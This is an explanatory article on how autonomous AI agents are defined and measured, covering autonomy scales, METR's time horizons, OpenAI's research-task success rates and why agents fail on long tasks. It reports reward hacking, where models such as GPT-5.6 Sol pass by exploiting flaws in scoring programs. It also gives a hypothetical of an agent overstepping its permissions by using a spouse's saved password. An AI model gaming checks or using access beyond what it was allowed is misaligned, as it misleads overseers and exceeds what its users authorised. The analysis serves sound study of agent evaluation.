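# Near-term autonomous AI agents, and how long human-AI teamwork will lead in creative work

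## What does it mean for an AI system to act without human direction?

Autonomous AI agents are software systems, built around large AI models, that take actions toward a goal with little or no human supervision. They repair code, search the web, fill in forms and operate other programs. Their spread has raised two forecasting questions: whether the most capable agents could work without human direction in the near term (roughly to the end of 2028), and how long people working with AI will stay ahead of AI working alone in creative work such as music, writing and pictures. Both answers depend on who decides what to do and who judges the result, which the word "autonomous" doesn't specify.

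### Models, tools and the harness

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini. At the core of each is a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Without added tools, it can only turn an input into an output, such as a question into an answer, and cannot open a file or send an email.

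An AI agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web browser, a mail account or a program that runs code. The model produces a request in an agreed format, for instance to run a test on a piece of software. A second program, called the harness (also the scaffold, or orchestration code), reads the request, runs the test and adds the output to the model's input. The model then produces its next request, and the loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit and ends the run. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest agents as also having a workspace, with files, logs and permissions that persist from one step to the next.

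Not everyone uses "agent" in this way. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition, and note that the term may refer to a program that calls one tool or to one that pursues a long objective. They compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Neither requires the system to choose the task. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, states that an autonomous agent plans for goals the user has specified and acts without approval at each step. In ordinary technical usage, then, an autonomous agent works on a task that someone has given it.

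### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Unsupervised execution means carrying out a task that a person set, with nobody checking the steps. A self-driving car does this when its owner types in an address and reads a book during the drive.

Self-direction means choosing a goal or problem to pursue that no person has set. For example, an assistant with access to a household's e-mail is self-directed if it starts looking for a cheaper electricity contract when nobody has mentioned electricity, even if the household is delighted with the result. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign blame to AI, makes the same distinction between self-sufficiency and self-directedness, which includes generating one's own goals.

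An agent acts beyond scope when it takes steps that nobody authorised toward a goal it was assigned. For example, an agent told to claim an airline refund might get stuck at a login page, find a saved password belonging to the owner's spouse, and use it. The agent is still pursuing the owner's goal rather than one of its own, but it has no permission to use the password.

Evidence that a system is autonomous in one of these senses is weak evidence that it is autonomous in the others. A car can drive unsupervised for years without ever picking a destination, and an agent that breaks rules to finish its assignment may still be unable to find a worthwhile one for itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 commercial agents, explicitly uses "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition.

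The boundary of self-direction blurs when the request is vague. To enter the index, an agent had to be able to pursue high-level objectives, and Staufer and colleagues give the example "make money". A person who types those two words has set a goal but left the agent to choose the business, product and customer, and such choices are most of what direction normally consists of. It seems better to treat self-direction as a matter of degree, based on how much of the choice of problem remains after the person has made the request.

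A rival definition disregards where the goal came from. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls an agent autonomous only if nobody retains authority over it. The self-driving car doesn't qualify because its owner can override the trip, and neither does the assistant with its electricity contract, as long as the household can call it off. This definition is about human oversight, a person's ability to see, check, correct or stop what an agent does. Oversight can vary separately from who chooses the goal. An agent could select its own problems under close supervision, or pursue an assigned one with no supervision.

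### Five decisions in any piece of work

Who directed a piece of work can be judged more exactly by dividing the work into five decisions: setting the goal, planning how to reach it, executing the plan, evaluating the result, and releasing it or stopping. The table shows these decisions for an agent that fixes a software bug and for two songs from a music generator, a model that turns a written request into finished audio. These cases are illustrative, and real projects will differ in the details.

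| Decision | Agent fixes a software bug | Song from a one-line request | Song worked over with a generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Person asks for the fix | Person, in a sentence | Person |
| Planning | Agent proposes, person picks the approach | Generator | Person writes the words and the structure, generator fills in the rest |
| Executing | Agent | Generator | Generator, with edits by the person |
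| Evaluating | Automated tests, then the person | Nobody, beyond one listen | Person, comparing many versions |
| Releasing or stopping | Person accepts the fix | Person uploads what came back | Person |

The one-line song is AI-alone work, in which the person gives at most a short request and accepts what comes back. The same person uploaded the song, but that doesn't make it teamwork, because no choice they made after the request changed the song. The song in the last column is human-AI teamwork, in which both sides make choices that change the result. Whether the team's song is better than the generator's is a separate question, about synergy. The row for evaluation matters most for what follows. A bug fix is largely a verifiable task, one whose result a machine can check quickly by running tests. A song is a judgment task, because no test suite can establish whether it is good.

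Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures how people and an AI agent divide decisions in software work. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. The agent also did more between messages when it made more of the decisions, taking about eight actions per prompt where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 where the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

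The 70% figure combines goal-setting with planning and part of evaluation, because Anthropic's "planning" includes what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. A person could therefore choose every goal and still make only 70% of these decisions. The study also left out non-interactive use, where the agent runs with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic calls that a substantial share of activity, and people probably make fewer of the decisions there.

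### Scales of autonomy, and what they leave out

Engineers graded how independently machines operate long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as the case where such a scale became a basis for regulation.

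Several later frameworks for AI agents have adopted the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Each level is named after the user's role. The paper illustrates them all with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model, tools and computer the same throughout. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's draft plan, does some of the work and can take control at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who can comment, answer questions and pause the agent, but may have no way to take over. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent chooses its own sources and datasets, returning to the user only when it needs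 a password, is blocked or needs sign-off. At level 5, the user is an observer, who receives a finished report and can read a log and press an emergency off-switch while the agent works.

This scale measures how much involvement the designers left for the user. It deliberately excludes skill, so a weak agent that never asks before acting can rank at the top while a very capable one that must always ask ranks near the bottom. It also excludes the choice of goal. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so even a level 5 agent is acting on another party's request. The user can be another AI agent, which means that a level 1 agent under constant direction may have no person directly involved. To find out whether a human directed the work, one has to trace the chain of requests back to its start.

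The proposed test also risks confusing autonomy with capability, which are meant to be separate in the paper. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent reaches some threshold of success. The least involvement needed determines the agent's level of autonomy. But an agent can fail the unaided run because its makers designed it to stop and ask, or because it couldn't do the task. The test would need to distinguish these two causes.

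In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assess an agent's autonomy by reading its harness, without running the agent. Working with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, they score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy: the actions the agent can take, the environment it can reach, whether its sequence of interactions is fixed or open-ended, how it consults a human, and how well anyone can observe it. Much of this depends on settings in the code. For example, the parameter for human input can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never", and with "never" the agent does not wait for a person once it has started.

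Three researchers scored ten applications in this way. Seven of the ten got the highest autonomy rating for human consultation, and eight got it for actions, generally because they could execute arbitrary code. Agreement between the raters was fair overall, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.30 for actions, where developers' custom tools made the code harder to interpret. The method is inexpensive and carries no risk of the agent doing damage during the test, but it misses behavior that emerges only when the agent runs. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after each mouse click. The code alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the actions do. The team leaves goal-setting to future work.

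*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) has the scheme that comes closest to addressing who chose the goal, but it treats this separately from autonomy. It grades autonomy from 0 to 5 by how far a system can act without its principal's oversight, and grades goal complexity on another scale. An agent generates its own goals only at the top of the goal scale, so a system could be fully autonomous without setting its own goals. That top grade also combines two abilities, inventing goals and interpreting vague ones, and the second is much closer to what present agents are for. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), which is about supply chains, keeps the two apart. In its scheme, an agent first takes over execution, then forming tasks, then breaking down goals, and finally interpreting goals, while a human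 owns the goal at every level. The most autonomous agent might work out what "keep the shops stocked" requires this week, but a human would still decide whether to run shops.

None of these scales helps much with agents that act beyond their scope. A level 4 agent should seek approval before consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues list reliably recognising those actions as an open problem. A scale by Mirsky, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies to its test agents, is more relevant because it grades whether an agent detects that a situation exceeds its competence and hands over to a person. The agents in that study sent e-mail, ran commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably identify when to defer to their owner. The study rated them level 2, one below the level that requires such a handover.

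### The same model on a short or a long lead

An AI system's autonomy depends on its deployment, including its settings and permissions, as well as on the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as emerging from the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design. In Claude Code, for example, the user must approve each action by default but can switch to automatic approval, and the same model then runs unattended. Staufer and colleagues found similar variation within single products, where ordinary chat is at level 1 of Feng's scale and a "deep research" mode is at levels 3 to 5.

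Organisations decide how much an AI agent may do without human direction according to the harm a mistake could cause. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades "allowed autonomy" by how much accountability an organisation will accept for an agent, judging the model, the harness and the surroundings together. Someone can undo a coding agent's changes to a repository, but commands to a chemical plant may be irreversible, so the same model could reasonably be given wide autonomy in the first job and none in the second.

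Removing the approval step does not make a model more capable or extend its time horizon, which is how researchers express the length of task it can finish. Staufer and colleagues placed browser agents at levels 4 and 5 in their index for 2025, and some of those agents gave users no way to intervene between the prompt and the result. If that counts as "working without human direction", a forecast that agents will do so has already come true. A useful forecast for 2028 has to specify which tasks the agent completes, how reliably it completes them, whether anyone would let it run on work that matters, and whether a person chose the work.

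## How long a task can an AI agent finish on its own?

The usual measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, counted as the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025. In METR's tests, the strongest model of spring 2026 had a 50% success rate on software tasks that would take a skilled person about 16 hours. Records of everyday work at OpenAI and Google give much shorter time horizons, in minutes rather than hours if the agent has to succeed 80% of the time. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and much of a researcher's daily work has none of these features.

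### How METR measures a time horizon

METR explains its method and publishes its results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to jobs that would take a professional up to 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer.

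METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. About four people attempt a typical task, and METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

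The AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR tries each model on a small practice set to pick a suitable harness, then runs it six independent times on every task in the main set. The runs have limits on time and on the amount of text the model can process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct their scores.

METR then fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Nguyen and Fithian write it as

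ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where t is the human time and p is the probability that the model succeeds. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance has odds of 4 (four successes for each failure) and a 50% chance has odds of 1. The number α reflects how able the model is on these tasks, and β is how steeply its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through p = 0.5. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

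A 16-hour horizon describes how long a task takes people, though people often take it to mean how long the agent works. The agents METR tests are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't measure the volume of work. An agent that solves a thousand separate one-hour maths problems has done a one-hour task a thousand times, since a thousand people could have shared out the problems. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

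At its 50% horizon, an agent tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having even odds on each. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If the runs of a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures), but 83% were. A user who runs a failed task again will therefore often get another failure.

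### From two horizons to a 40-hour task

A model's 50% and 80% horizons are enough to reconstruct its whole curve of success rate against task length. For example, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon was roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam.

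The odds of success are 1 for a 16-hour task and 4 for a 4-hour task. Halving the length twice quadruples the odds, so each halving doubles them. In the formula, β is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69, and the odds for a task of t hours are 16 / t. For a 40-hour task, the odds are 16 / 40 = 0.4, so the chance of success is 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that this older model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Both figures come from METR's earlier task suite.

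| Human time for the task | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 33% |
| 40 hours | 29% | 22% |

Mythos Preview has more than three times the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, but its predicted advantage at 40 hours is only seven percentage points, because the curve for Opus 4.5 is much flatter. That flatness may be partly an artefact of fitting a separate slope to each model. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version of the formula in which all models share one slope, β, and it predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. If Opus 4.5 had the same slope as Mythos Preview, its predicted chance of finishing a 40-hour task would be 11%, half the figure in the table. No task in TH1.1 is as long as 40 hours, so the bottom row extends the curve past the data and is weak evidence of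 how either model would do on a real week of work.

The curve can also give a horizon for 99% success, the reliability that many users would want. The odds of success at that level are 99 to 1, which Mythos Preview reaches on tasks of 16 / 99 hours, or about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), makes the same point about any success level from 95% up, where the scoring would have to be almost free of errors.

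### Measurements near the upper limit of the tests

Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

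The interval is wide because METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails a good share of the harder tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR (2026) had already tried to address this problem in TH1.1 by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But people had been timed on only five of those 31, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and the other lengths are estimates. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that this suite's measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

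Cheating also makes an agent's time horizon harder to measure. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several reviewers then decide on the score.

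The two figures for Sol differ by a factor of about 25, which is a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The gap is so large because a model this strong has few failures that don't involve cheating. Once the cheating runs count as successes, so few failures remain that the fitted curve reaches 50% only at a length far beyond the longest task. Neither way of scoring fully settles what Sol can do, because a run in which it cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. The low figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to leave the agent unsupervised, because a user who wants working software doesn't get it when the agent cheats.

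METR has responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new suite, TH2, which has more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones did. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) puts the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase in a year. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the earlier doubling time as four months, so the longer tasks have not revealed a slowdown. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, where they did much worse than on coding.

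The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some professionals fail are harder than the successful professionals' times suggest. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be 7 or 37 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

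If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change only if that factor grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, and has asked METR for the data to check.

### Does human time measure difficulty for an AI?

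The horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models, as they are across METR's suite as a whole. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates human task times from model performance, inferred the difficulty of METR's tasks from which models solved them. In a linear fit, the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.81).

To find where the straight line relating task length to difficulty fails, Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with a curve whose slope could vary, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes 2 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30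 minutes to 5 hours, even though both increases are tenfold and look equally large on METR's chart.

This flexible curve predicted the results of held-out tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the corrected horizon fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval. The best models passed that range some time ago, so the correction mostly affects how much progress the older part of the chart represents. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

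They also gave each model an ability score without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores closely matched METR's horizons, more closely than the horizons from their own improved method did. METR's chart may therefore show fairly well how fast models are improving at this kind of software task, but show less reliably how many hours of human work each improvement represents.

The re-analysis is also relevant to TH2. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to continue the straight line. Difficulty might level off again at 50 or 100 hours, or climb steeply. If it levelled off, a small improvement in the model would greatly lengthen the horizon. A steep climb would slow the horizon's growth even if the model kept improving at the same rate.

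### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are much tidier than most paid work. METR has rated them on 16 "messiness" factors, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a mean score of 3.2 out of 16, with no task above 8. METR says the tasks differ from real work because they are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope and involve little outside context.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that because of these differences, the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Drawing on METR's own list, he points out that the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, seldom limit the available resources, and very rarely penalize mistakes. Automatic scoring also limits what the tasks can require, which removes much of the need for value judgments. Lee adds that in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing,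 that goals change during a project, and that colleagues can disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance fell substantially when METR assessed the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. An agent can write code that passes every test but that a project maintainer would reject.

The human times also come from an artificial situation. The professionals had never seen the project, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code might need a fraction of that. Witkin also objects that the sample of people is very small and biased toward METR's peers. On ErnestScribbler's figures, that could plausibly make the horizons wrong by a factor of about two, but would have little effect on their growth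 unless the bias differed between short and long tasks.

The chart shows that models have rapidly become able to complete longer pieces of well-specified software work unsupervised. That matters to a large industry, so Witkin goes too far in saying that the chart tells us almost nothing. It cannot show how models would do with a vague request in an unfamiliar company, and we need records of real use to learn that.

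### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed records so far. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

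Agents' success rates vary widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two more of OpenAI's figures, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure. Agents are thus more dependable at monitoring and explaining systems than at building them. Task length could explain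 some of this difference, since answering a question is usually quicker than writing an inference system.

In an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI described using an AI classifier to examine researchers' sessions with their agents and judge whether each task had succeeded. The tasks came with no scoring program, and no one timed a person doing them. OpenAI sorted them by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, and left out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. If those were mostly half-finished or disputed work, the published success rates are too high. The classifier could also miss faults that appear later, and TechRadar notes that tasks that seem complete can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

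The two posts aren't directly comparable. The September post counted a task as a success even if the researcher had stepped in along the way, which happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and OpenAI had revised its method by then.

OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may also come from changes in the tasks its researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports. As people learn what agents are good at, they will give them more of it, and the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. They may also grow more ambitious and delegate harder work, which would lower the rate and hide real progress. METR avoids this problem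 by giving every model the same tasks.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn, but the chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. By Naam's reading, Google's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to around nine minutes.

### Naam's case against the benchmark

Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark charts greatly overstate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. His figure for OpenAI is an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. He first raised the success rates that OpenAI reports, to avoid counting failures against the model when researchers gave it ambiguous or impossible tasks or its tools broke. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his conclusions much.

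For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five additional ECI points, so a newer model's horizon can be estimated from its score. The estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its 16 minutes, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its nine minutes. Naam finds a larger gap, of more than 100 times, with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, which predicted that agents would be completing months-long software tasks by now. The team behind it has since revised its forecasts.

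The benchmark figure in Naam's comparison is a projection, because METR had not measured the newest models at the time. Using the four hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview, the gap with OpenAI's figure is a factor of 15 instead of 33. That comparison favours the agents, because OpenAI's researchers were probably using stronger models by October.

Much of the gap may come from differences in the human times. METR's professionals are new to each task, and Naam acknowledges an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, nine hours on METR's scale could correspond to about 55 minutes on OpenAI's, which is three or four times the actual figure of 16 minutes. Naam is right that a tenfold correction can't close the whole gap, but messier tasks could explain the rest, and METR's own studies predict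 a drop of that kind.

The choice of 80% also matters a great deal, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible as written. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the possible requests to succeed on 80% of all requests. On the curve for Mythos Preview, 94% success corresponds to one-hour tasks and 80% to four-hour tasks, so the impossible requests alone would cut the measured horizon from four hours to one. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and his 16-minute figure depends on having estimated its size correctly. Errors in the estimated task lengths also lower the 80% horizon, because they mix short tasks in with long ones and flatten the curve.

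To check how much depends on the 80% threshold, we can apply METR's formula to OpenAI's published rates. The calculation below uses the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and does not adjust for faulty requests.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
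| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The fit is crude because it draws a curve through two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data, so the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, it shows how the same records can support very different impressions. Over seven months, the implied 50% horizon grew with a doubling time of about five months, not far from METR's, while the implied 80% horizon barely moved. Naam's claim that progress is much slower than the forecasts rests on 80% horizons between June and October and would look considerably weaker at 50%.

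His choice of threshold is still reasonable for judging unsupervised work, because someone has to check everything done by an agent that fails half the time. METR reports that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. OpenAI's figures suggest that this may not hold in practice, because agents are quickly becoming able to do longer tasks but only slowly becoming reliable on short ones. The next releases from OpenAI and Google should show whether that pattern is real, especially if they include success rates for tasks under an hour and let independent researchers examine those rates. Naam points out that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

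Some evidence suggests that the benchmark horizons are too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a machine can run) and converted a very large game to run on another system. Each project would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people expected and better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest.

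These projects and the failures at OpenAI are compatible because the tasks are very different in how clearly they are defined and how easily the agent can check its work. A C compiler has a published standard that defines what it must do, and a huge number of existing programs to test it on, so the agent can find its own mistakes and keep going for as long as the budget lasts. A researcher who asks for changes to an inference system may give the agent two sentences of instructions, and may not know exactly what they want until they see the first attempt.

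## Why do agents fail on long tasks?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, and agents often fail to notice or undo them. Simple probability describes how the chance of a mistake builds up, but it leaves out recovery, which often decides whether an agent finishes.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so a success or failure on one doesn't change the odds on the next. The agent then completes the task with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The number of steps at which it has a success rate of s is

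n = ln s / ln p

which gives 69 steps for 50% success and 22 steps for 80%.

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, because the error rate falls tenfold. The same improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps, so scores on short questions can seem to level off while the length of task that a model can finish is still growing quickly.

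The same paper tests whether the steps are independent. The researchers gave models a complete plan and all the information they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total. The steps got no harder, but the models became less accurate as the run went on, partly because of their own earlier errors. When the researchers planted more wrong answers in the record of previous steps, the models made more mistakes on the next step. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it.

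### Do agents have a half-life?

It is often unclear what counts as a step, which could be a mouse click or an entire program. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring tasks in human working time, as METR does. His model assumes a constant hazard: the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would take. If T is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

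0.5^(t / T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 50% horizon is about 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent when Ord was writing, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which he considered within the margin of error. Later measurements fit less well. The ratio is about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview and nearly 11 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the success rates on OpenAI's research tasks in October imply a ratio of about 8. These agents do worse on short tasks than a half-life would predict, and better on very long ones. With a half-life of 16 hours, Mythos Preview would have an 84%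 chance of completing a four-hour task and an 18% chance of completing a 40-hour task, while METR's formula gives 80% and 29%.

Under the half-life model, an agent's 99% horizon would be only about one-seventieth of its 50% horizon. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would take about four years to reach today's 50% horizon. If horizons doubled every four months, it would take about two years.

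Ord also noticed that people's success rates fall more slowly on longer tasks than a constant half-life would imply. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant hazard rate, they would have about a 6% chance of success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting their earlier mistakes, or only because the data combine people of different ability.

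### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

By 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". An agent that had got through the first few hours would then be less likely to fail in the next hour, which would reassure anyone who leaves an agent unsupervised.

Zhao's paper shows that a curve of success rates against task length can't establish this. The curve compares different tasks, and mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its combined 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio between them is 4.5, compared with 3.1 for each kind of task alone. At longer lengths, almost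 all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks, so the failure rate appears to drop. Zhao proves that if METR's formula holds and the ratio is at least four, a mixture of constant hazards could have produced the whole curve. A hazard that rises during every task could also have produced it.

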